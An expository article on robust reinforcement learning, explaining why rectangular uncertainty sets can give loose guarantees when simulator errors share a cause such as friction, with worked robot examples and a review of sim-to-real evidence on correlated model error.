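# Correlated model error and the limits of rectangular robustness guarantees

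## What does a robust reinforcement learning guarantee say?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions. After each action, the program receives a numerical reward and enters a new situation. Over many trials, it adjusts its rule for choosing actions to collect more reward. Trials on a real robot are slow and break things, so engineers usually train in a simulator and then transfer the rule to the robot. The simulator is always somewhat wrong. Robust reinforcement learning tries to account for this error in advance. The designer specifies a set of possible environments, and training looks for the rule with the best worst-case performance across the set. This produces a rule and a lower bound on its average performance. The bound holds as long as the real environment is in the set.

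Ou and Bi's *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. It dates the modern form to 2005, when Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, extended the standard solution method to the worst case. Both 2005 papers and nearly all later theory assume rectangularity, which means that the model's error in one state places no constraint on its error in any other. But a simulator's errors can be linked across states. For example, if an engineer sets the friction coefficient too high, it is too high for every patch of floor.

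### A robot and a crate

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a crate to a mark at the edge of a loading dock. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic short. In the starting state, the robot can push the crate or fetch a trolley. Pushing brings the crate to the dock with probability 0.75; otherwise the crate jams and the job fails. At the dock the robot has to brake, and the crate stops on the mark with probability 0.75; otherwise it slides off the edge. The trolley never fails, but delivery takes nine steps by trolley and only two by pushing. The robot earns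 a reward of 1 for delivering the crate and 0 otherwise.

The *transition kernel* is the full table of these probabilities, with one row for each pair of state and action. The row for "start, push" has 0.75 under "dock" and 0.25 under "failed". A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent one can use everything that has happened so far, so it can learn as it acts.

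To compare policies one needs a single score. Most of the theory uses the *discounted return*, in which a reward that arrives t steps after the first step counts for γᵗ of its face value, with γ a number below 1. The lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define it for a policy π and a kernel P as

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the expectation runs over all the trajectories that π and P can produce. With γ = 0.9 the trolley earns 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Pushing earns 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75, about 0.51, so pushing is better.

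The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward. The dock has value 0.75, and if the robot pushes, the start has 0.9 × 0.75 times the value of the dock. Dynamic programming computes each state's value from the values of its successors. For a stationary policy, the values are given by v = (I − γL)⁻¹r, where L holds the state-to-state probabilities under the policy and r holds the expected one-step reward from each state. The matrix inverse multiplies probabilities from different states together, as in the product 0.75 × 0.75 in the robot example. The harm from an error in one row of L therefore depends on the other rows, which is why it matters whether errors in different states are correlated.

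### From one model to a set of models

In this theory, the simulator's table, or a table estimated from data, is the *nominal model*. The best policy for the nominal model may perform poorly in the real system. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure and can change over time, and a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. Even unbiased errors cause a problem. An optimizer picks the policy with the highest estimated return, and that policy ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the errors happen to favor it, so its real return is, on average, lower than the estimate. This is the "optimizer's curse", and Ou and Bi add that in a sequential problem the mistaken belief persists through the whole planning period.

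Aljalbout and colleagues separate the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the *performance gap*, the difference in one policy's return between the two. Engineers care about the performance gap, and a robust guarantee is a way to draw conclusions about it from what they can measure or guess about the reality gap.

It starts from an *uncertainty set* U, the kernels that the designer wants the policy to withstand. The usual recipe takes everything near the nominal model. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, admit for each state and action every distribution whose L1 distance from the nominal row (the sum of the absolute differences between entries) is at most some *radius*. The robust problem is then

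max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P).

For a fixed policy, the inner minimum is the policy's *worst-case value*, and computing it is called *policy evaluation*. People often picture the whole problem as a game against an *adversary* who picks the worst kernel in U. In Grand-Clément's formulation, the controller can adapt its decisions as the trajectory unfolds, but the adversary chooses one kernel before the start and keeps it. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also considered an adversary who may change the kernel at every step. They thought a fixed kernel matched statistical estimation better but made the problem harder to solve, and they used the changing kernel as a pessimistic stand-in.

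In the warehouse example, suppose the engineers know only that each of the two 0.75 probabilities lies between 0.6 and 0.9, which is an L1 radius of 0.3 around each row. In the worst case for pushing, both are 0.6 and the return is about 0.32. Fetching the trolley still returns 0.43, so the robust policy does that. If the simulator was right, the robust policy's return is about 0.08 lower than the return from pushing.

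### The certificate

Take any policy π and any uncertainty set U. If the true kernel P₀ belongs to U, then

R(π, P₀) ≥ min over P in U of R(π, P).

The claim holds because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value for any one member. It holds for any shape of U and any policy π, optimal or not. We call it the policy's *certificate*.

The guarantee is a modest claim about expected return, which is an average over many runs, so a robot with a high guaranteed return may still drop a crate on a particular run. It assumes that the list of states and, in most of the theory, the rewards are correct. If the true transition model P₀ lies outside the uncertainty set U, the guarantee gives no information, and the policy may perform well or badly.

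The condition is also strict, because a kernel belongs to a row-by-row set like Petrik and Russell's only if *every* row is within its radius. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics part of the reality gap as an average divergence over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. A simulator can have a small gap by this measure and still fail the condition because of one state that the robot seldom visits.

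How would anyone know that U contains the truth? The usual answer is to build U from data, and then the certificate acquires a probability. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a history of observations to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, and then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over that region. The policy achieves at least that value with confidence 1 − β. Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise, and it takes one line. Write z* for the optimal worst-case value and π* for the policy that attains it; both depend on the data, because U does. Whenever U contains P₀ the certificate applies, so the first event below includes the second and is at least as probable:

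Pr( R(π*, P₀) ≥ z* ) ≥ Pr( P₀ ∈ U ).

The left side can be much larger than the right, because the bound still holds if the true kernel falls outside U only in a row that hardly affects the return, or falls outside on the favorable side.

The meaning of a "95 percent" guarantee depends on whether it is frequentist or Bayesian. Petrik and Russell point out that in the frequentist reading the true kernel is fixed and the dataset is random, while in the Bayesian reading the dataset is fixed and the kernel is random.

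Petrik and Russell also give a radius for the frequentist case. With S states, A actions and n observed transitions from a given state and action, an L1 radius of √((2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ)) makes the lower bound valid for all the policies they consider simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. A designer can therefore choose the policy with the same data that produced the set. For ten states, two actions, a thousand observations of each pair and 95 percent confidence, the radius is about 0.16, so the adversary can shift 0.08 of probability from good successors to bad ones in every row. Halving the radius takes four times the data. Petrik and Russell think such sets are far too cautious, because the guarantee covers every policy when only one will run. They construct smaller sets that keep the guarantee for the optimal robust policy.

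A radius that an engineer picks by judgment has no such probability. The conditional certificate still holds, but the engineer has no measure of how likely its condition is to be met. This is usually the case when the error comes from a simulator's physics rather than from a finite sample of transitions.

### One floor or two

The robot pushes and brakes on the same floor, and a grippier floor makes the crate harder to push but easier to stop. Suppose that, from the slickest plausible floor to the grippiest, the chance of a successful push falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.6 while the chance of a successful stop rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.9. Each probability still ranges from 0.6 to 0.9. But the case that ruled out pushing had both at 0.6, which no single friction value can produce, because the floor would have to be grippy at the start and slick at the dock. The worst cases are now the two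 extreme floors, and each gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, about 0.49, which is better than the trolley.

The engineers know the same things about each state as before, but the link between the states has reversed the decision. Both certificates for pushing are true. The figure of 0.32 is a valid lower bound for any real floor, but a loose one, because it was calculated for a floor that doesn't exist. A shared cause doesn't always matter this much. If a slick floor made both pushing and braking worse, the adversary would choose the same floor in both states, and the link would leave the worst-case value of pushing at 0.32.

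Model error with a shared cause is called *correlated misspecification*. A set is *coupled*, or non-rectangular, if the choice of kernel in one state restricts the choice in another. In *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity*, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) object to rectangular sets because they let the adversary perturb each state independently of the others, even though all the transition probabilities may depend on a few underlying factors.

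*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives an example with more states, in which a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability of successful communication at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the known weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the position, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' unknown reliabilities. Given the weights, these two reliabilities determine the probability at every position. The standard method estimates a separate interval [l, u] for each transition and treats the intervals as unrelated. Schnitzer and colleagues turn each interval into a constraint, l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u, and keep only the pairs (θ₁, θ₂) that satisfy every constraint. Data from one position can then narrow the range at another, even one with no data.

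### Two meanings of "correlated"

People use "correlated" both for a constraint that links the rows of an uncertainty set and for statistical dependence between the errors themselves. The constraint restricts which kernels the designer admits and involves no probabilities. Errors are statistically dependent when, across the simulators an engineer might have built or the datasets they might have collected, a large error in one state makes a large error in another more likely. The friction example has both, so they are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other.

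Linked rows with independent errors are common in statistics. Nilim and El Ghaoui imagine a controlled experiment that starts from each state in turn and counts where the system goes next. With separate trials for each state, the sampling errors in different rows are independent. Yet the natural confidence region, which admits every kernel whose log-likelihood summed over all the rows exceeds some threshold, does link the rows, because a kernel that fits one row badly has to fit the others well. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, describe the same effect for a region that puts a single quadratic constraint on the whole transition matrix. The link here is a budget for total error. (Nilim and El Ghaoui then give the link up. Their algorithm works row by row, and allows each row the entire budget, as though all the other rows fitted the data perfectly.)

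Wang and Si's other example is similar to the friction one. A patient's transitions between health states depend on genetic and demographic factors, so an error about one factor changes many rows. A budget would be a poor choice here, even though it is also a coupled set, because it suits problems where many errors are unlikely to be large together. When a shared factor such as friction is wrong, many large errors should be expected together. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) recounts that, in robust optimization generally, the classical ellipsoidal and budgeted sets got their probabilistic guarantees from the assumption that the uncertain parameters are independent.

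The opposite combination, dependent errors in a set with no links, arises whenever a designer draws an interval around each row and ignores the common cause. Such a set can still accurately describe which errors are possible. Grand-Clément notes that a random vector with independent components has a rectangular support, meaning that every combination of the components' possible values can occur. But a rectangular support does not imply independence. Two errors may be strongly correlated while every combination of them remains possible. The dependence then affects only the probabilities of the combinations, which a worst-case calculation ignores.

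Most robust guarantees come from uncertainty sets that treat the states' errors as unrelated, but many of the errors they are meant to cover may share a cause. This raises the questions of what such a guarantee still certifies when errors are related, and how much performance must be given up, or computation added, to get a better one.

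## Why do most methods treat each state's error as independent?

The main reason is computational. Dynamic programming solves a problem one state at a time, and it can handle an adversary the same way if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in the others. Rectangular sets have this property by definition. For general sets, even policy evaluation is NP-hard, which probably rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) say that theory and applications have concentrated on rectangular sets because of this hardness and the complicated policies that general sets can require, but neither reason is evidence that real errors are independent.

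### Mixing rows

An uncertainty set U is *sa-rectangular* if a designer can describe it by giving, for each state s and action a, a set U_sa of possible rows, and U contains every kernel that takes each row from its own U_sa. In mathematical terms U is a Cartesian product:

U = ∏ U_sa, over all states s and actions a.

Petrik and Russell's L1 sets, with a separate radius for each row, have this form. An *s-rectangular* set is a product over the states only:

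U = ∏ U_s, over all states s.

Here a member of U_s is a block of rows, one for each action in state s, and the rows within a block can depend on each other. For example, a designer might cap the total deviation from the nominal model across all actions in a state, so a large error for one action leaves less room for errors in the others. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

An exercise in Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a test for s-rectangularity. We can combine any two kernels in U into a third by choosing one of them for each state and copying all of that state's rows from it. The set U is s-rectangular exactly when every kernel built this way is also in U. The test for sa-rectangularity is the same, except that we choose a kernel separately for each row.

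The warehouse floor fails this test because copying "push" from the grippiest floor and "brake" from the slickest gives 0.6 and 0.6, which no floor produces. On a plot of one probability against the other, the possible floors form a line from the top left corner of a square to the bottom right. The separate intervals from 0.6 to 0.9 allow the whole square, which is where the word "rectangular" comes from.

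The square is the line's *rectangular extension*, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. To construct the extension of a coupled set U, one collects all the blocks of rows that occur in U for each state, then allows every combination of blocks across states. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define this s-rectangular extension and a larger sa-rectangular one, which also breaks the links between actions. Adding kernels to a set cannot raise the worst case, so a policy's worst-case value over either extension is a valid lower bound for the original set. The sa-rectangular bound is never tighter than the s-rectangular one.

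### One state at a time

For a known kernel, the best value of a state is the highest expected reward plus discounted next value that any action offers. An sa-rectangular set adds a minimum over the rows:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in U_sa of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. This is the *robust Bellman equation* for sa-rectangular sets. Value iteration solves it by repeated substitution. It starts with any guess for v, computes the right side for every state, takes the results as the new v, and repeats.

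As an example of one step, suppose a state has two actions, no immediate reward, and three possible successors whose current discounted values are 10, 6 and 1. The nominal rows are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for action A and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for action B, so A is worth 7.0 and B is worth 6.2. Suppose the adversary can change each row by an L1 distance of up to 0.4. The most damaging choice shifts 0.2 of probability from the best successor to the worst, which lowers each action's value by 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. In the worst case A is worth 5.2 and B is worth 4.4, so the state's new value is 5.2.

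The inner minimum often has a formula, so the computer doesn't need to search for it. In *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023) show that for L1 sets the adversary's effect is a penalty equal to the radius times half the gap between the highest and lowest discounted values. Here that is 0.4 × 4.5, or 1.8 again. They assume the radius is small enough that the adversary never needs a negative probability, and they treat the case where some transitions are physically impossible separately.

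Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to less than one percent of its initial size. The crate problem takes fewer rounds. All values start at zero, and each success probability can lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The first round gives the dock its worst-case value of 0.6, and the second gives pushing a value of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, about 0.32. The reward for using the trolley is nine steps away, so it takes nine rounds to reach the starting state, where it raises the value to 0.43 and changes the preferred action.

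When U is rectangular, the separate minima in each state together give the worst case over whole kernels. Grand-Clément's notes explain why by fixing a stationary policy and treating the adversary as the decision-maker. In each state, the adversary picks a block of rows from U_s, the robot collects its reward, and the system moves to the next state. This is an ordinary MDP in which the adversary's actions are blocks of rows and the rewards have the opposite sign. In an ordinary MDP, choosing an action in one state never restricts the choice in another, so the set of stationary policies is a Cartesian product. A rectangular U gives the adversary the same freedom, so the standard theory applies to the adversary too.

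A single kernel is therefore the worst one from every starting state at once. In a discounted problem with no final step, an adversary who can change the kernel over time also does no more damage to a stationary policy than one who must fix it at the start, because a fixed rule is already optimal in an ordinary MDP. Nilim and El Ghaoui's assumption of a changing kernel therefore doesn't make the guarantee more pessimistic in this setting.

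### A coin against the adversary

The two kinds of rectangularity can lead to very different guarantees. In an example based on one in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, there is a single state where action 1 succeeds with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, and p can be anything from 0 to 1. Success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the episode ends.

The same p appears in two rows of one state, so the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. Its sa-rectangular extension has a separate success probability for each action, and the adversary can set both to 0. The worst-case value is then 0 for every policy, so the certificate is useless.

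With the link in place, the adversary can't make both actions fail. If the robot chooses action 1 with probability x, its expected reward is

xp + (1 − x)(1 − p).

For a fixed x, this is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 0, where it equals 1 − x, or at p = 1, where it equals x. The worst-case value is the smaller of these two numbers. It is one half if a fair coin picks the action, and still zero if either action is chosen with certainty.

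The robust Bellman equation for s-rectangular sets has to allow for such coins. It replaces the choice of an action with the choice of a probability π(s, a) for each action:

v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P(s) in U_s of Σ π(s, a) P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

where the sum now runs over both actions and next states. The computer has to solve a small zero-sum game in each state. In the sa-rectangular case the adversary can spoil each action separately, so mixing them gains nothing and some single action is always best.

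The same effect appears when the actions in a state share a limited error budget. In the earlier example with A worth 7.0 and B worth 6.2, suppose the adversary has an L1 budget of 0.4 for the two rows together. If the robot always chooses A, the adversary uses the whole budget on A's row and the value falls to 5.2. If the robot tosses a fair coin, any error the adversary puts in one row does harm only half the time. The average nominal value is 6.6 and the expected damage is 0.9, so the robot is guaranteed 5.7. Kumar and colleagues derive the optimal mixture for a family of such budgets. The robot ignores every action whose value is below a threshold. It chooses among the others with equal probability for an L1 budget, or in proportion to how far their values exceed the threshold for an L2 budget, which limits the sum of squared deviations.

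The theory for s-rectangular sets also requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its kernels. Suppose the robot plays the coin game repeatedly, with one step to act and one to return, γ = 0.9, and a reward of 1 for leaving the success state. If p can only be 0 or 1, a robot that remembers the first result knows p and succeeds on every later try. Its worst-case return is about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy. If p can be anything between 0 and 1, the adversary chooses one half, so remembering the first result doesn't help and both policies get 2.37.

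Grand-Clément proves that for any s-rectangular set that is convex and compact (closed and bounded), some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, even among history-dependent policies. For sa-rectangular sets, the policy can also be deterministic, and the set doesn't have to be convex.

### From an economist's axiom to fast code

In 2003, the economists Epstein and Schneider used "rectangular" to describe sets of beliefs that a person can update one period at a time without later wanting to abandon the original plan. Dynamic programming needs a similar property. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed the sa-rectangular theory in their 2005 papers. Le Tallec's 2007 thesis and the 2013 journal version of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's paper were among the works that extended it to s-rectangular sets.

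At first this extension was slow to compute. Wiesemann and his co-authors solved the game in each state with commercial optimization software, which according to Ho and colleagues limited them mainly to small problems. Ho and colleagues instead pick a target value and compute, for each action separately, how far the adversary would have to move that action's row to lower the action's value to the target. If the distances add up to no more than the state's budget, the adversary can force the state's value down to the target, and the algorithm tries a lower target. Otherwise it tries a higher one. In the example with a budget of 0.4 and a target of 5.7, action A needs a distance of about 0.29 and B about 0.11, which together equal the budget.

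For S states and A actions, an ordinary round of value iteration takes on the order of AS² operations. The 2026 algorithm takes AS² log S for L1 budgets, compared with AS³ log S for the best earlier method. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, and ignoring constant factors and the computation needed for extra precision, the ordinary round takes about 10 million operations, the 2026 algorithm 100 million and the earlier robust method 100 billion. Budgets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, need about as many operations as L1 budgets. L2 budgets still need more, at AS³. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues had already reduced the computation for both L1 and L2 sets to that of the ordinary problem, but with their restriction on the radius.

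So robustness to rectangular errors now costs little more than no robustness at all. A method for coupled sets has to compete with that.

### Why other sets fail

An engineer can run value iteration on a coupled set U, and it converges as usual. But Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the result is the worst-case value over the s-rectangular extension of U. In each state, the computer minimizes over all the kernels in U but uses only the rows for that state. The possible rows in each state are the same in U as in the extension, so the minimum is also the same. For pushing the crate, the result is 0.32 even if the engineers supply the correct friction line, for which the true worst case is 0.49.

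The question is then which sets always have the same worst case as their extension. Two states are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the robot succeeds with probability p in state X and with probability 1 − p in state Y, where p is the same unknown number between 0 and 1. Success earns 1 and ends the episode. The worst case for X is p = 0, the worst case for Y is p = 1, and dynamic programming correctly gives each state the value 0. Now let a fair coin decide where the robot starts. Dynamic programming averages the two values and gets 0 again. The true expected reward is

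½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. The separate minima are both correct, but no kernel in the set attains them together.

Grand-Clément and colleagues formalize this observation as a condition called *simultaneous solvability*. If each transition has a payoff c(s, a, s′), then a kernel P has a total in each state s, which is the sum of P(s, a, s′) c(s, a, s′) over the actions and next states. The condition requires that, for every assignment of payoffs, at least one kernel in U gives the lowest total in all the states at once. The set with X and Y fails because, with a payoff of 1 for success, the lowest total requires p = 0 in one state and p = 1 in the other.

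For compact sets, Grand-Clément's notes prove that three properties are equivalent:

- Dynamic programming gives the correct optimal worst-case value over the convex hull of U, for every reward function, every discount factor and every starting distribution.
- U is simultaneously solvable.
- The convex hull of U is s-rectangular.

The *convex hull* of a set consists of all weighted averages of its members. If U is already convex, it is its own hull, and U itself has to be s-rectangular.

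The first step of the proof shows that if dynamic programming finds the true worst case, then simultaneous solvability holds. This is simplest to show for policy evaluation, the case that Grand-Clément and colleagues treat. Suppose the discount factor is 0, so that only the first time step counts. The robot starts in a random state, chooses all actions with equal probability, and receives the payoffs c as rewards. Dynamic programming gives the average of the separate minima. If this is the true worst case, some kernel in U attains that average. No kernel can go below the minimum in any state, so this one must reach the minimum in all of them.

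The second step shows that a convex set U with this property must be s-rectangular. Suppose it isn't. Then its rectangular extension contains a kernel Q outside U. Since U is convex and closed, there is a payoff function whose total over all states is lower at Q than at any kernel in U. (In the X and Y example, Q is the kernel that fails in both states, and the payoff counts successes. The total is 0 for Q and 1 everywhere on the line.) But by simultaneous solvability, some kernel in U attains the lowest total in every state, so no kernel in the extension can have a lower overall total, which is a contradiction. The last step, from s-rectangularity back to dynamic programming, reuses the adversary's MDP and adds an argument that the robot and the adversary can solve their game state by state.

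The convex hull appears in the theorem because of sets like the following one. With two states and one action each, two probabilities describe a kernel. A set U that contains only the four corners of the unit square and its center fails the swap test, since mixing (0, 0) with (½, ½) gives (0, ½), which is missing. Dynamic programming still evaluates every policy correctly, because the center is never worse than all of the corners and so doesn't affect the worst case. This exception doesn't help with a set like the friction line, which is already convex.

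### Where did the robot start?

A second converse theorem in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* concerns policies instead of values. In a problem with at least two states and two actions, a compact convex uncertainty set must be s-rectangular if, for every reward function and discount factor, a single policy is optimal from every starting distribution. This holds even if the policy can remember the past. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set must be sa-rectangular.

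The example with X and Y shows why this property is so demanding. Suppose the robot also has a safe action in both states that always earns 0.4. If it certainly starts in X, gambling on p guarantees nothing, so it should play safe. If the start is chosen by a fair coin flip between X and Y, gambling in both states earns exactly one half on average, and no other policy guarantees as much. The best action in X therefore depends on how likely the robot was to start in Y, even though a robot in X knows it isn't in Y and has the same actions and the same information about p however the start was chosen.

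The apparent paradox comes from the order of events. The designer chooses the policy and the adversary chooses p before the coin toss. A value of p that hurts the robot in X helps it by the same amount in Y, so the two gambles offset each other for the designer. After the toss the robot faces only one of them, and if it recalculated its worst case in X, it would switch to the safe action. Dynamic programming can't account for the offset because it works backward from later states and values each one without regard to the others the robot might have reached. With a rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst p for each state separately, so there is no offset to account for.

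### For all rewards

Both theorems require dynamic programming to work for all rewards. They therefore prove that, for a convex set that isn't s-rectangular, it fails on some problem, which may not be the one an engineer has. If a slick floor makes both pushing and braking worse, for example, dynamic programming finds the correct answer, 0.32, even though the set is coupled. Grand-Clément and colleagues defend the strict requirement by arguing that a model of uncertainty should be useful in every application, but someone with one robot and one task may reasonably accept a model that works for that task.

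A weaker requirement is that dynamic programming work whenever the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose X and Y both lead to a state G with probability p and otherwise to a state B. Under such a reward, G and B each have the same value no matter where the robot came from. The adversary sends the robot to the lower-valued state as often as possible, so the same p is worst for both X and Y. If the robot instead earns 1 for going from X to G and loses 1 for going from Y to G, the worst cases are opposite and dynamic programming can fail. Grand-Clément and colleagues call a set *weakly compatible* if dynamic programming evaluates every policy correctly for all rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Several coupled sets are weakly compatible, including some factor models, in which a few shared quantities determine all the rows.

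The benefit is limited because value iteration always computes the worst case over the rectangular extension. Whenever its result is correct for a coupled set, the coupling has not changed the result. Weakly compatible sets may describe the physics better, but Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that these sets "do not provide a genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance."

They also suggest that this weakens the practical case for non-rectangular models. That goes too far if it includes coupled sets outside the class they analyze. The friction line isn't weakly compatible, because with any sensible values for the dock, a delivered crate and a failed run, the worst case is a floor that is grippy at the start and slick at the dock. In this example, the coupling reverses the choice between pushing and the trolley, but an engineer can't get the higher return of 0.49 from ordinary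 robust value iteration.

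## Are simulator errors correlated across states?

Experiments on robots suggest that a simulator's errors in modeling the motors and body are mostly correlated across states, because correcting a few parameters improves predictions over a wide range of motions. But this evidence is indirect, since the researchers were trying to improve simulators, not test rectangularity, and none of them estimated the correlation between errors in different states. In some experiments, most of the error also remained after the correction.

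### What to measure

The performance gap doesn't show whether errors are correlated across states, although *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define the sim-to-real gap. In the crate example, the simulator predicts a return of about 0.51 for pushing. Suppose that many real runs average 0.486. The floor might be slicker than the engineers thought, so that pushing succeeds with probability 0.9 and stopping with probability 0.6. It might be grippier, with those two probabilities swapped. Or the error might be unrelated to the floor and affect only the row for pushing, where the real probability is 0.72 instead of the simulator's 0.75. All three explanations give exactly 0.486. Many robotics papers report only overall performance, such as how far a robot jumped or walked, which shows whether a correction helped but not whether the error was shared.

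*Physical AI* (2026) recommends a more informative test, which is to replay identical commands in simulation and on the hardware and compare the responses. Let f(s, a; θ) be the simulator's prediction of the next state, where θ is a short list of physical parameters. If these parameters are off by a small amount Δθ, the error is approximately

error(s, a) ≈ J(s, a) Δθ + e(s, a),

where J(s, a) is the sensitivity of the prediction to each parameter, and e(s, a) is the part that no choice of parameters would remove. The first term links the states because the same Δθ appears in all of them. With 13 parameters, 13 numbers determine this part of the error everywhere. The second term can be different in each state.

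Fitting θ to recorded motions removes the first term, as far as the data allow. If the error on new motions then falls a lot, much of it had a shared cause. The remaining error gives only an upper limit on the local part, because it also includes sensor noise, shared causes missing from θ, and any inaccuracy in the fit.

Better predictions on new motions are evidence that errors share a cause, but long stretches of error are not, because one early mistake in a replay shifts everything after it. A simulated robot may be wrong for a whole second because of a single error at the start.

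### How far does one mistake spread?

The mass and inertia of a robot's parts enter its equations of motion in every state. If the simulated trunk is too light, the simulated legs need too little force whenever they carry it. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), identifying these parameters is often the most effective first step in closing the gap between simulation and reality for two-legged robots, and contact with the environment is the next major contributor to that gap.

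Friction inside a joint acts whenever the joint moves, while friction with the ground matters mainly when a foot or a crate is close to slipping. One number can't fully describe ground friction, because surfaces vary and debris adds unpredictable disturbances, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out. The warehouse with a single friction coefficient is therefore an extreme case. A floor with dry and oily patches would fall between the line and the square.

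Motors have their own inertia, damping and delay, and each distorts motion differently. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compares an actuator's measured response with models that have one wrong parameter. Wrong damping mainly changes the response to slow commands, and wrong inertia changes the response to fast ones. A wrong delay shifts every response by the same amount of time, which is a larger fraction of a cycle for fast commands.

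*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) gives a formula for damping and inertia. The real joint's response differs from the simulated one by the fraction

(I x + D) / (J x + d) − 1,

where I and D are the simulated inertia and damping, J and d are the real ones, and x is a frequency variable. For very slow motion this is close to D/d − 1, and for very fast motion it is close to I/J − 1. If the real inertia is 25 percent higher than the simulated one and the damping is right, slow motion is correct, but the real joint responds 20 percent less than the simulated one to fast commands. The error varies from state to state, yet two ratios fix all of it. (The formula leaves out friction and external loads, which act as separate disturbances.)

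Saturation, the limit on a motor's torque, affects only states that require high torque. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He et al., 2025) models the delivered torque as κ tanh(τ/κ), where τ is the commanded torque and κ is the saturation level. The motor delivers about 2 percent less torque than commanded when the command is a quarter of κ, and 24 percent less when it equals κ. A simulator that omits saturation is therefore nearly right for gentle movements but wrong for every violent one. *KlaskTron* (2026) describes a motor model that learns both the delay and these limits from recorded commands and speeds.

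The battery can limit all the motors at once. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to run at about 4 meters per second in simulation. The real robot peaked near 3 meters per second, where it reached the limit on the current its battery could supply, so no amount of walking data would have revealed the simulator's error.

Other errors come from mechanisms that the simulator lacks. Real links bend, gears have play, and parts wear and heat up. No value of mass or friction fully reproduces these effects, but they can still correlate errors across states, since a flexible link affects every state in which it carries weight. Engineers often correct for them with a *residual model*, a network trained on real data to adjust the simulator's inputs or outputs.

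Contact is the most likely source of errors confined to a few states. Real surfaces deform, stick, slip and separate, and simulators approximate this behavior with simpler rules that have no effect while nothing touches. Numerical errors also concentrate in states with contact. *CENIC* (2025) reports that simulators with discrete time steps have trouble with rattling, unstable contact forces and objects passing through each other. Errors in the shapes of objects may come closest to being independent, because an error in the model of a cup gives an engineer no information about errors in the model of a drawer, although each error affects many states.

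### Fitting a few numbers

The simplest experiment uses a single motor. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) recorded a motor with a 210:1 gearbox under known loads, then simulated ten seconds of motion from the same starting point with the same commands. Their baseline, a network trained on test-stand measurements, was off from the real joint angle by an average of 14.20 milliradians, or about 0.8 degrees. A model with three fitted parameters (stiffness, damping and inertia) was off by 8.73 milliradians on data outside the training set. A network with about 1,200 parameters was off by 7.54.

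The small gain from the larger network suggests that the correction needed differed little between regions of the motor's states. The network's inputs were the commanded angle, the actual angle and the speed, so it could have learned a different correction for each region. The initial drop from 14.20 is weaker evidence. The test stand had measured mostly steady motion, which made the baseline poor.

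Kovalev and colleagues also let the simulator apply whatever torque best matched the test recording at each time step. This reduced the error to 2.86, which is a limit on the simulator's fit, not a prediction error. The gap between 7.54 and 2.86 probably includes effects of what the motor did earlier, since the network had no memory. Neither a rectangular nor a coupled uncertainty set describes such effects well if its states record only angle and speed. In a walking test, another small robot covered 1.64 meters after the correction instead of 1.12, but this measures only task performance and can't help separate these explanations.

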